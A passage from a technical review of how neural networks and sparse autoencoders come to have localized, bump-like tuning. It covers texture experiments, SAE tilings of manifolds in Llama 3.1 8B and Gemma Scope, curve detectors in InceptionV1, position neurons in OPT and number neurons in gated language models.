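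In a control experiment, the same network trained on Gaussian textures with the same correlations between pairs of pixels. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, but the localized weights disappeared and all the units had wave-like ones. The localization must therefore have come from statistics that pairwise correlations don't capture, such as those that produce sharp edges.

They also analysed a single hidden unit whose weight changes depend on two terms. One term depends on pairwise correlations, and the other on the fourth-order cumulant, which measures how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what pairwise correlations explain and is zero for Gaussian data. With both terms, the weights became localized as the data became less Gaussian, but they stayed spread out when only the pairwise term was used.

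The localized units did not become sparse the way ICA's outputs did. In a smaller network trained on a one-dimensional version of the task, the kurtosis of the units' summed inputs fell below that of a Gaussian as their weights localized. ICA had raised the kurtosis of the simulated place cells almost tenfold.

### Which data produce localized weights

Lufkin and colleagues worked out how a single ReLU unit learns this task. Their theory assumes that the data are translation-invariant, that distant pixels are almost independent, and that a texture and its negative are equally likely. Early in training, the weight from pixel i then changes at a rate proportional to

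φ(aᵢ) − [(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w]ᵢ

Here aᵢ is the correlation between that pixel and the unit's total input for the texture with longer correlations. The list of weights is w, and the covariance matrices of the two textures are Σ₀ and Σ₁. The second term depends only on pairwise correlations and mainly limits the size of the weights. The function φ depends on the distribution of individual pixel values and determines whether the weights localize.

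If the pixels are Gaussian, φ is a straight line, approximately 0.80a. If every pixel is either 1 or −1, φ curves upward:

| Correlation a | φ(a), Gaussian pixels | φ(a), pixels of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Doubling the correlation doubles the growth term with Gaussian pixels, but makes it about 2.4 times as large with ±1 pixels. If the weights on a group of neighbouring ±1 pixels happen to be slightly larger than the rest, their lead therefore grows.

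An approximation to φ implies that weights should localize when the pixels' excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian) is sufficiently negative, and should not when it is sufficiently positive. Pixels of ±1 have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

Simulations with 30 random starting points per setting confirmed both predictions for a single unit. Lufkin and colleagues measured localization with a score that is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 1/n if the weight is spread equally over n pixels. The score was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was clearly negative and near zero when it was positive. In a separate test with ±1 pixels, the equation predicted the exact location of the peak in 26 of 28 runs.

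They also proved that, under a mild condition on the two covariance matrices, the final weights for data from an elliptical distribution are sine waves, not bumps. Elliptical distributions have probability contours that are ellipses, and many of them are non-Gaussian. Simulations with three elliptical distributions produced weights within 4–10% of a fitted sine wave. In one of these, the unit's summed input had infinite kurtosis, so strongly non-Gaussian input to a unit isn't enough to localize its weights.

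The rule also held in networks with 10 hidden units and a sigmoid activation function. Their weights became localized when the training data had an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and wave-like when it was 3.28. The results were less uniform when the output weights were also trained. A network of ReLU units trained on data with an excess kurtosis of −1.17 learned mostly localized weights in the examples shown, but some units had wave-like weights.

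ICA learned localized features from data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, although the theory predicts that an ordinary network would learn waves from the same data. Positive excess kurtosis is typical of sparse data, which has many values near zero and a few large ones. Explicitly searching for sparse or independent features can therefore localize weights on data where ordinary training does not. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary training localizes weights by finding sparse structure in the data.

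These results come from artificial textures, and the localized weights lack the orientation preference of neurons in the visual cortex. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification don't develop localized weights without pruning or special regularization. The mechanism is well supported for the textures, but it probably doesn't explain in general what large image models learn.

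### Localized weights and localized activity

Olshausen and Field, Ingrosso and Goldt, and Lufkin and colleagues all studied weights localized over input pixels. In the place-cell models, activity is localized over a latent variable, such as position, which shapes the network's inputs but isn't itself one of them. A unit can have either kind of localization without the other.

For example, suppose a unit has nonzero weights only in the top left corner of an image, and we measure its tuning to the brightness of the whole image. The unit's activity can keep rising as the image brightens, which gives a ramp rather than a bump. Conversely, the place-like units that ICA produced could receive input from all 100 grid cells, whose fields covered the whole room. The units' activity was localized because contributions from different grid cells added up in one place and largely cancelled elsewhere.

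Localized weights imply localized tuning in the special case where an image contains a single bright pixel on a background of zeros. If the pixel is at position s, a unit's activity is σ(wₛ + b), where wₛ is its weight from that pixel, b is its bias and σ is its activation function. The unit's tuning to the pixel's position is then its pattern of weights passed through σ. But the textures Ingrosso and Goldt used fill the whole image and have no such position, so the localized weights in their network are not evidence of place-like tuning.

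Sparsity pressure was sufficient to localize both weights and activity in several of these models. The texture experiments show that it isn't necessary for localized weights. The best evidence that it isn't necessary for localized activity is that nonnegativity alone produces half-circle bumps on a ring, but these are much broader than typical place fields. Place-like tuning disappeared in the two comparisons that removed the preference for sparse or non-overlapping activity while keeping the inputs fixed (the controls with grid cells and the dense autoencoders). Predictive networks would be a counterexample if they kept narrow place fields after every penalty on their activity was removed.

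## How a sparse autoencoder produces localized features, on known shapes and in Llama 3.1 8B

The place-like units described so far belong to networks that learned their own code, whereas an SAE re-encodes activations that another network has already computed. The earlier example of a circle, with points x = (cos θ, sin θ), can also show what nonnegativity and sparsity pressure each contribute.

Two perpendicular directions can reconstruct every point in a plane exactly if their coefficients can take either sign. If the coefficients must be nonnegative, two directions can reconstruct only the points that lie between them, so reconstructing every point exactly takes at least three.

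### What each constraint does on a circle

Suppose an SAE has n features with directions spaced evenly around the circle, s = 360°/n apart. A point at an angle φ past one direction, on the way to the next, is the sum of those two directions with coefficients

sin(s − φ) / sin s and sin φ / sin s

Both coefficients are nonnegative, so two active features are enough to reconstruct the input exactly whenever n is at least 3. Each feature is active from one neighbour's direction to the other's, so its bump is 2s, or 720°/n, wide.

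Because the reconstruction is exact for every n, the error gives no reason to prefer narrow bumps to wide ones, but an L1 penalty does. The two coefficients add up to cos(φ − s/2)/cos(s/2), and the average of this over the circle is

tan(s/2) / (s/2)

with s in radians. If the SAE may use only one feature per point, the best it can do is to use the nearest direction. The share of the variance it then loses is 1/2 − sin s/(2s).

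| Features n | Bump width, two active | Mean L1 norm | Bump width, one active | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 | 90° | 18% |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 | 45° | 5% |
| 16 | 45° | 1.01 | 22.5° | 1.3% |

The L1 norm of a code that reconstructs x exactly can't fall below 1, because x and every feature direction have length 1. Four features can reconstruct the circle exactly, but sixteen do so with a lower L1 penalty, so the penalty alone favors narrower bumps. The gain from adding features shrinks quickly, since each doubling of the number of features n removes about three quarters of the remaining excess over 1.

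By contrast, a hard limit such as TopK favours narrow bumps on this circle only when k is too small for an exact reconstruction. With two active features allowed, sixteen features do no better than four, so narrowing the bumps has no benefit under TopK. The bumps do narrow when only one feature may be active, because adding features then reduces the error.

With signed coefficients, a direction can also represent points on the opposite side of the circle. Four directions spaced 45° apart over half the circle can then replace eight nonnegative features without changing the L1 norm or the error. Each coefficient has a positive bump around its own direction and a negative one 180° away. So sparsity narrows the tuning, and nonnegativity makes it one-sided. *Representing Data by a Mixture of Activated Simplices* (2014), which fits data with the faces of a polytope, requires nonnegative coefficients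 for the same reason. Without that constraint, a direction learned for one part of a manifold could have a negative coefficient in a distant part.

Rotating all n directions by the same angle leaves every number in the table unchanged, so this calculation doesn't determine where the bumps go. Two training runs could produce features with different preferred angles and be equally good.

The calculation assumes the best possible coefficients, but an SAE has to compute them with one linear layer and a ReLU. On a circle, such an encoder can only produce cosines shifted up or down, with negative values set to zero. For four features, the best coefficients have exactly this form. For eight, the ideal curve has a kink at its peak, which a cosine lacks, but truncated cosines of the same width still lose only about 0.9% of the variance.

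Trained SAEs do find codes of this kind. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs divided the circle into narrower arcs, and the total loss fell slightly each time. The gain was probably slight because, according to the table, going from 4 features to 24 with a penalty weight of 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 0.03 on points of length 1.

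Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018) had already used the effect on purpose in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*. They required nonnegative coefficients in a sparse code for images and learned 10 to 20 times as many features as the input had dimensions. With that many features, they could treat neighbouring ones as samples along a manifold and interpolate between them almost linearly.

Models may also divide up a manifold without an SAE. In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah and Batson asked why a vision model would use about ten neurons for the orientation of curves when two, for the sine and cosine, would be enough. They trained a toy autoencoder with a ReLU output on many variables arranged in a circle, and saw hints that it broke the circle into discrete units. But each input variable was already a bump over the angle, so some of the localization came from the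 data. They also suspected that the finest divisions were a failure of training.

### Subspace capture, shattering and dilution

Real activations carry many variables at once. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the flat subspace that contains it. For example, one angle specifies a point on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions of activation space.

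They then define three ways an SAE might represent one of these manifolds. In subspace capture, a fixed group of features, no larger than the dimension of the manifold's subspace, rebuilds every point on the manifold to within a chosen error, using the activities the SAE actually gives those features. In shattering, different features are active on different parts of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, the sets of active features overlap heavily from one part to the next, but no small group can rebuild the whole manifold. On the circle, 36 features would be shattering if one were active at a time and dilution if ten were.

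A nonnegative code cannot achieve literal subspace capture, in which k features span a k-dimensional subspace, if the manifold is centred on zero. The k feature directions would be linearly independent, so each feature's activity would have to average to zero because the points do. A nonnegative activity averages to zero only if it is always zero. An SAE therefore needs at least one extra feature, or 2k features in total if it uses a positive and a negative direction for each dimension. A manifold centred away from zero can avoid the problem because its features can vary around a positive average.

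Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture follows under certain conditions. Suppose that k of the SAE's directions span the manifold's subspace exactly, and that the SAE rebuilds the manifold with an error of at most λ. Suppose also that no two directions in the whole SAE have a dot product larger in size than μ, where

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Then an idealized decoder captures the manifold with an error of the same order as λ. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a manifold that needs four dimensions.

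The idealized decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the unexplained remainder and then refits all the coefficients. These coefficients can be positive or negative, so the theorem describes what is possible with the learned directions, not what a trained ReLU encoder does with them.

The condition on μ allows the SAE at most k directions in the manifold's k-dimensional subspace. Any k + 1 unit vectors in that subspace would include a pair whose dot product is at least 1/k in absolute value, which violates the condition. This rules out tiling by assumption, along with the extra directions that a nonnegative code of a centred manifold requires. The theorem is therefore better read as a statement about signed codes, or about manifolds away from zero, than as a prediction for ordinary SAEs.

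### A test on 48 known shapes

To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 manifolds they chose, with six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred each manifold on zero, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of one random point from each of four random manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

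They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million such samples, with k ranging from 3 to 25. They then scored how well the SAEs captured each manifold by picking a few features for it and measuring how much of the manifold's known contribution those features could reconstruct from their actual activations.

The results fell into three regimes. At low k, the SAEs shattered the manifolds. At intermediate k, a compact group of features spanned each manifold's subspace. At high k, the SAEs diluted the manifolds, meaning that many redundant features were active for each point and individual features became less specific. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this progression to "increasing sparsity", but they mean increasing k, which lets more features be active and so makes the code less sparse in the usual sense.

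Shattering here was messier than on a single circle. At low k, unrelated manifolds often shared features, so a feature with a narrow range on one manifold could also be active on others. A limit of three or four active features leaves at most about one per manifold in each sample, so this sharing isn't surprising.

The best k is less clear. The capture score peaked near k = 4, while a separate analysis of which features fire together gave the cleanest groups at k of about 8 to 16. Counting dimensions supports the higher range. The eight types of shape need 21 dimensions in total, or about 2.6 each, so four active manifolds need about 10.5. An SAE that uses one active feature per dimension would need k = 10 or 11 to rebuild a typical sample exactly.

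The way the capture score is computed may be part of the reason for this disagreement. Features are picked one at a time, each for the direction that explains the most remaining variance, and everything along that line is then removed. For the four-feature code of a circle, the first two picks could be right and up. This would leave no variance for left and down to explain, so they would not be added. But the actual activities of right and up reconstruct only half the circle's variance. The code therefore gets a lower score even though it is nearly as compact as nonnegativity permits.

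Their count of the features that represent each manifold has a different limitation. It includes only features that are active on at least 10% of the manifold's points, so it would miss nearly all the features in the finest tilings. If 16 features tile a circle with two active at a time, each covers 12.5% of it and all are counted. With 24 features, each covers 8.3% and none are counted.

These problems cast more doubt on where the boundaries between the regimes lie than on whether the regimes exist. Because the data stayed the same, the test is good evidence that k changes how an SAE divides a known shape. But all the SAEs had codes that were both sparse and, in practice, nonnegative, so the test doesn't separate the effects of sparsity and nonnegativity.

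*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test, using a similar mixture of known shapes. It groups directions into blocks and allows signed coefficients within each block. In two of its three designs, the model keeps the k blocks with the largest L2 norms. On a circle, a block of two perpendicular directions has a norm of 1 at every angle, however its axes are rotated. Selecting blocks by norm therefore doesn't favor localized tuning within the block, unlike an L1 penalty on separate features.

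Their block models recovered 93–97% of the variance of the individual shapes, out of a possible 99%. A TopK SAE recovered about 53% and shattered the shapes. The shattered reconstructions are more informative than the score, because some of the gap is inevitable if the score allows the SAE only one feature for each shape. A single direction can explain at most half the variance of a centred circle.

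Fel and colleagues expect shattering to be optimal when a sparsity penalty applies to separate directions and the data lie on a curve. They also argue that a ReLU limits a block, because nonnegative coefficients can reach only a cone within the block's subspace. They replaced the ReLU in another group's multi-dimensional model with a signed code and selected whole blocks, which raised recovery from about 71% to 85%. This supports a role for nonnegativity, but they made both changes together, so the improvement could have come mostly from selecting whole blocks.

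### Years, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues next trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, collected on 500 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). They used the L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs, along with two others. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features across a batch of inputs, and Matryoshka trains nested groups of features of increasing size. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 features. Of the 25 SAEs they list, the main analysis included only the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance.

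To find manifolds, they wrote sentences that differed in one variable, such as "They are 40 years old" with the age changed each time, and recorded the activation at the last token. The activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for temperatures a curved line. (Moving the raw activations along these shapes also changed the model's output.)

They then repeated the capture test. The explained variance rose as they added features, and levelled off only when the number of features in the group was well above the manifold's dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these manifolds.

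This conclusion is probably right, though the measurement somewhat exaggerates the effect. A nonnegative code may need up to twice as many features as dimensions, and the scoring method has the same difficulty with opposite directions as before. Llama also has no known contribution to compare with, so some of the extra features may explain variation unrelated to the year or the temperature. These problems don't easily explain a plateau far beyond the dimension, but they make the exact size of the group hard to interpret.

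The tuning curves show the localization more directly. For each SAE, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activity of the top ten features against the year. Many features responded smoothly over a limited range of years, and their ranges overlapped. Others carried information about the decade. Most SAEs also had features that responded to the last digit of the year, so they were active once every ten years.

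A feature that repeats every ten years has grid-like tuning in one dimension. But the repetition may come from how years are tokenized rather than from nonnegativity or sparsity. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits a year such as 1987 into 198 and 7, so the last token, where the activations come from, is the final digit. A feature that responds to the digit 7 would be active in 1977, 1987 and 1997 regardless of how the model represents dates. The repetition would also be consistent with the helix if one turn corresponds to ten years, because a feature pointing across the helix is active once per turn.

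For days of the week, the evidence comes from maps of activation space. Each map shows points sampled from the three-dimensional space around the circle of days, coloured by the SAE feature that is most active at each point. The maps have a region for each day. TopK SAEs divided the space into angular sectors, while L1 SAEs produced straighter boundaries, so the type of SAE affects the shape of the regions. The maps are weaker evidence of localized tuning than the curves for years, because colouring points by their most active feature always divides a space into regions, even if every feature is active everywhere.

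The temperature features are less obviously bumps. According to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's account of its own work, a feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the range and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. The ON and OFF ramps of an energy-efficient nonnegative code would also produce this pattern. We can't tell whether these features are bumps or ramps without knowing whether their activity peaks before the end of the range or keeps rising.

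Plots for colour and sentence length also show some features that respond to several separate ranges or to broad ones. The Llama results therefore show a redundant code in which many features are localized, some are periodic and others have no simple tuning, rather than a clean tiling by single-field features.

### Finding the features that share a manifold

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many features, someone who doesn't already know the manifold has to work out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping features with similar directions often fails, because the features that capture a subspace may be nearly perpendicular to each other, and features that tile neighbouring parts of a manifold needn't point in similar directions.

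They look instead at which features fire together. For each input, they record only whether feature i is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how strongly features i and j tend to fire together or apart once the state of every other feature is fixed. If Jᵢⱼ is zero, the two are independent given all the others. The correlation between two features can be high just because both tend to fire with a third, and the Ising model is meant to remove such indirect links.

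The signs of the couplings should also indicate the regime. Couplings within a group are positive under capture, where the features fire together, negative under shattering, where they exclude one another, and mixed under dilution. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group to get a score between −1 and 1, then combine this score with the group's size.

This test can also misclassify nonnegative codes. In the four-feature code of a circle that is present in only some inputs, right and left are never active together, nor are up and down, so these two pairs have negative couplings. The other four pairs have positive couplings because two features being active together indicates that the circle is present. The average is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Depending on the cutoff, the test could classify this compact code as diluted because a nonnegative feature can't represent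 both ends of an axis.

In Llama, the signs within groups were mixed, which Bhalla and colleagues count as further evidence of dilution. Mixed signs also arise in the circle's compact code, so the late plateau in explained variance is the better evidence.

The couplings worked fairly well for the more basic task of finding groups. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, the top three for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one feature is active when another is separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction and correlation between activities both failed to separate them. The test was easy compared with sorting tens of thousands of features, though, because there were only nine and the researchers picked them knowing which groups they belonged to.

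They also ran the whole procedure, without labels, on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features and k = 64. It found separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, whose features followed the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the pattern of joint firing, and diluted manifolds don't form well-defined groups.

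### When a larger SAE keeps tiling the same manifold

A feature that an SAE spends on a finer tiling is one that it can't spend on something else. Michaud and colleagues ask when this becomes a serious waste. They treat training as a budgeting problem. Activations contain many concepts, concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and an SAE that spends nᵢ features on it has a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) whenever it occurs. The SAE has N features to distribute so as to

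minimize Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

An SAE needs only one feature for a concept that is simply present or absent. If all concepts are like this, an SAE with N features learns the N most frequent ones. But if a concept is a manifold, extra features may keep reducing the loss on it.

To see how this affects the budget, they assume that frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss for every concept falls as n^(−β). The best allocation then gives concept i a number of features proportional to

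i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, the most frequent concepts take up a fixed share of the features, and the number of concepts found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times larger finds about five times as many concepts.

One common manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where the most frequent concept was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as it received more features, and all other concepts were either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. At the best allocation, an added feature reduces the loss equally whether it goes to the manifold or to the rarest concept found. For α = 0.5, this means β n^(−(1+β)) = i^(−1.5), where n is the number of features on the manifold and i is the rank of the rarest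 concept found. With β = 0.05, this gives about 2.9 million concepts. By the same equation, an SAE with 32,768 features uses nearly three quarters of them on the one manifold.

Whether β can be that small depends on the shape. On a circle, adding features stops helping after a few dozen. Higher-dimensional surfaces need far more features to tile finely, since halving the spacing takes twice as many features on a circle but 64 times as many on a six-dimensional surface. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres of various dimensions and measured a β of roughly 0.05 for dimensions 6 to 8, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features.

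The result changed when Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in length, between 0.5 and 2, as well as in direction. For both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, the loss then levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for a direction and one for its opposite, and the SAEs stopped tiling. Michaud and colleagues consider varying length more realistic, because concepts can be present to different degrees, and regard this result as the strongest argument that SAEs don't waste many features on manifolds in practice.

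The encoder probably explains this. A bump narrower than half the circle requires a threshold, and a fixed threshold gives the intended width at only one length. Suppose a feature is active within 45° of its direction for points of length 1, which requires a threshold of 0.71. A point of length 0.5 can't activate the feature, even if it lies exactly in the feature's direction. For points of length 2, the feature is active within 69°. Half-circle bumps need no threshold, so they keep the same width at every length, and their activity scales with the length of the point.

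This suggests that the finding may not carry over to TopK SAEs, which Michaud and colleagues did not test on these shapes. A TopK rule compares features with one another rather than with a fixed threshold, so it selects the same features for all points in the same direction, whatever their distance from the origin. If k is too small for an exact reconstruction, finer tiling reduces the error at every distance.

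For real SAEs, they leave the question open, because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes of most manifolds. To estimate α roughly, they ranked the features of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with exponents of about −0.57 and −0.74, and they suggest from this that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula, frequencies fall with an exponent of −(1+α), which would make α negative for both SAEs. If so, the most frequent concepts would not absorb most of the features.

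Michaud and colleagues also looked for fine tilings in the directions of trained features. If many features share a low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour that points almost the same way. In Gemma Scope SAEs, nearest neighbours were more alike than random directions, but few were nearly identical. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. The researchers examined these pairs in one SAE with about 262,000 features and found that the neighbour was always dead, with no activations in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live features responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before the sparsity penalty eliminated one of each pair.

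This check can detect only very fine tilings. With sixteen features around a circle, neighbouring features have a similarity of 0.92, and it takes 26 features for that similarity to exceed 0.97. The scarcity of near-identical directions in Gemma Scope is therefore evidence against huge numbers of features on one simple manifold, but it doesn't rule out tilings of ten or twenty features.

By contrast, in an L1 SAE with 7,680 features trained on the vision model InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of the features had a nearly identical neighbour. This could be tiling, but it could also be duplication, since the L1 penalty is the same for one feature with an activity of 1 as for two identical features with activities of 0.5 each.

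## Localized tuning measured without a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can test whether a network itself has localized tuning by recording its units and activation vectors directly. The best-known examples are a few years old and come from ReLU units, whose activity can't be negative.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten units in 3b, a middle layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curved edges of a particular orientation, and its activity forms a roughly Gaussian bump when plotted against the curve's orientation. As the curve turns, one unit stops responding and another becomes active. The network developed these units even though it was trained only to sort photographs into categories.

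Cammarata and colleagues also looked at the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU for one of these units. It is highest for curves near the preferred orientation, close to zero for some curves about 45° away, and most negative for curves further away. The peak is therefore already present before the ReLU, which removes the negative values on either side and leaves a bump about 90° wide. The peak may still depend on nonnegativity, because the whole network was trained with ReLUs.

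A ReLU unit with no threshold has a bump 180° wide on a plain circle. This unit's bump is narrower, probably because curves of other orientations inhibit it. A high threshold probably isn't the cause, because images with no curve also give sums near zero.

The unit is active in only 11% of cases. To check what activates it, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activity. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activity. Many of the other images contained faint curves that he had missed, so the true share is probably higher.

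A ReLU is not enough to give a unit a single field. Curve detectors in the two layers before 3b also have ReLUs, but many have a second, weaker field 180° from the first. Detectors that partly respond to straight edges would have this second field, because a curve has the same tangent after a 180° turn. The second field is gone by layer 3b.

The ten bumps in 3b leave two large gaps around the circle, which units with two preferred orientations help to fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports sparse features tuned to orientations in the gaps, so the model may represent some orientations through combinations of units.

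### Position neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found units tuned to a token's position in the text, from 1 to 2,048. The units are ReLU neurons in the feedforward layers (MLPs) of OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

Voita and colleagues recorded how often each neuron was active at each position and selected those whose on-off state had mutual information with position above 0.05. The test would miss a neuron that is on throughout one range of positions and off elsewhere only if that range covered less than roughly 1% of the positions.

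Some neurons were on at every position in certain ranges and off at all others, regardless of the text. Ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest model tiled the positions without an SAE. Their patterns were similar but shifted relative to one another, and all ten were needed to cover every position. But Voita and colleagues call these neurons oscillatory because they switch on and off repeatedly, so they resemble grid cells more than place cells. Other neurons were active only before or only after some position, which is closer to a ramp than to a bump.

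All the models had ReLUs, but only those below 6.7 billion parameters had oscillatory neurons, which were their most common type of position neuron. In a more controlled comparison, Voita and colleagues trained two versions of the smallest model, one with and one without explicit information about position. The version without it still learned neurons that were on only before or after some position, but no oscillatory ones. The version with it developed oscillatory neurons only late in training, somewhere between 150,000 and 300,000 batches.

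In these models, nonnegativity is compatible with both repeated fields and one-sided tuning. Which one develops depends on the network's input and how long it trains.

### Where activity is nonnegative in a transformer

A transformer keeps an activation vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer's attention heads and MLP read from this vector and add their outputs to it. Whether the nonnegativity argument applies depends on where in the model we measure.

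| Quantity | Possible values | Can we rotate the axes without changing what the model computes? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron in an MLP | Zero or positive | No |
| GELU neuron in an MLP | Positive, or negative down to about −0.17 | No |
| Gated neuron in an MLP | Any | No |
| Attention weight | 0 to 1, with a total of 1 | No |
| Residual stream | Any | Yes |

Llama, Qwen, Mistral and many other current models have gated neurons. In the usual version, a neuron computes two separate weighted sums of its input, u and v, and its activity is

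SiLU(u) · v, with SiLU(u) = u / (1 + exp(−u))

The SiLU function is a smooth relative of the ReLU and never falls below about −0.28, but v can have either sign, so the product can too. The sign of a gated neuron's tuning curve is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of all the weights in v and all the neuron's output weights turns the curve upside down without changing the function the model computes. Both signs can also carry meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron whose strongest positive values come from the English pronoun "it" and whose strongest negative values come from various Russian nouns and pronouns.

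Gated neurons still have meaningful axes, because applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately gives a different result from rotating the activities, applying the function and rotating back. A network can therefore have preferred axes without a nonnegativity constraint. Voita and colleagues cite this neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity as a reason to expect interpretable tuning in MLP neurons.

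Nothing requires the residual stream to be nonnegative or sparse. We can rotate all its vectors without changing the model's output if we also rotate the weights that read from it and write to it. In models like Llama, this is exact after we merge the normalization scaling factors into the weights that follow. The tuning curve of a single entry in the residual stream therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B read from the residual stream, so nonnegativity in the model can't directly explain bumps in their features' tuning curves.

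### Number neurons in gated models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found peaked tuning in gated neurons, whose activity can be negative. This suggests that peaked tuning doesn't require nonnegative activity. They measured how MLP neurons were tuned to numbers in 17 models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families, all of which have gated neurons. In every model, hundreds to thousands of the neurons that were well tuned to number had bell-shaped tuning curves.

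How common bell-shaped neurons seem depends on how researchers look for them. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with number, the top neurons all had responses that only rose or only fell as number increased, because a curve that rises and then falls has a low linear correlation. They then fitted a quadratic function to each neuron's responses and tested it on held-out data. Among the top 30 neurons by this measure, bell-shaped ones were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent in Qwen.

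A neuron's tuning curve could be bell-shaped because the neuron responds to particular digits rather than to the number they represent. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's tuning to numerals with its tuning to the same numbers written as words. For bell-shaped neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral, the average correlation between the two curves was 0.59 to 0.70, versus 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. Most of the bell-shaped neurons are therefore at least partly tuned to the number itself, though the margin over random neurons was modest in one of the Mistral models.

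These neurons are a counterexample to the claim that peaked tuning requires nonnegative activity, but they are weaker evidence against claims about localized tuning, because the criterion required only that the fitted curve have a negative quadratic term and a peak inside the range. A broad hump that never comes close to zero would meet this criterion, and so would one that becomes negative at both ends.

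The gate may also do some of the work of a ReLU. Suppose the residual stream represents a number n along a straight line. A ReLU neuron can then produce only a ramp. A gated neuron can multiply a rising ramp by a falling one, and if we replace SiLU with a ReLU for simplicity, its activity could be

[n − 20]₊ · (60 − n)

This product is zero up to 20 because of the gate. It peaks at 40, then falls because of the signed factor, returning to zero at 60 and becoming increasingly negative. So a gated neuron can have a bump over part of the range even if the number isn't represented on a curve. The bell-shaped neurons may work by a different mechanism.

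It's also uncertain how much the models rely on single neurons like these. For concepts such as Paris, Wu and colleagues found that forcing the most selective neuron to activate degraded the text without producing the concept, while adding a direction to the whole residual stream did produce it. The neurons' selectivity also fell by more than half on new examples.

### Steering along curves in Llama 3.1 8B

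Another approach is to study whole activation vectors. Bhalla and colleagues applied PCA to raw activations from Llama 3.1 8B and found that colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as the other dimension. Nearby points had similar meanings on this surface and on the shapes for days, ages and temperatures.

We can't tell from these plots whether the model has bumps, because PCA would turn a ring of bumps into waves. Linear decoding also leaves this unclear. In each of the 17 models, Wu and colleagues could predict a city's latitude and longitude from a weighted sum of activations, but such a sum can come from ramps, waves or bumps.

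Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the model uses these shapes by averaging the activations for each value of a variable, such as each day of the week, and moving activations gradually from one average to the next. On tasks that depended on the variable, such as describing a temperature in words or naming a colour from its code, the probabilities of the model's possible answers changed smoothly and predictably. This is good evidence that position along these shapes affects the output.

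It is weaker evidence that the curvature itself matters. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, a straight line between neighbouring days is at most about 10% closer to the centre than the circle is, so a small step along either would look much the same. Days also have no values in between, so temperatures and colours are better evidence for a continuous curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

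### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

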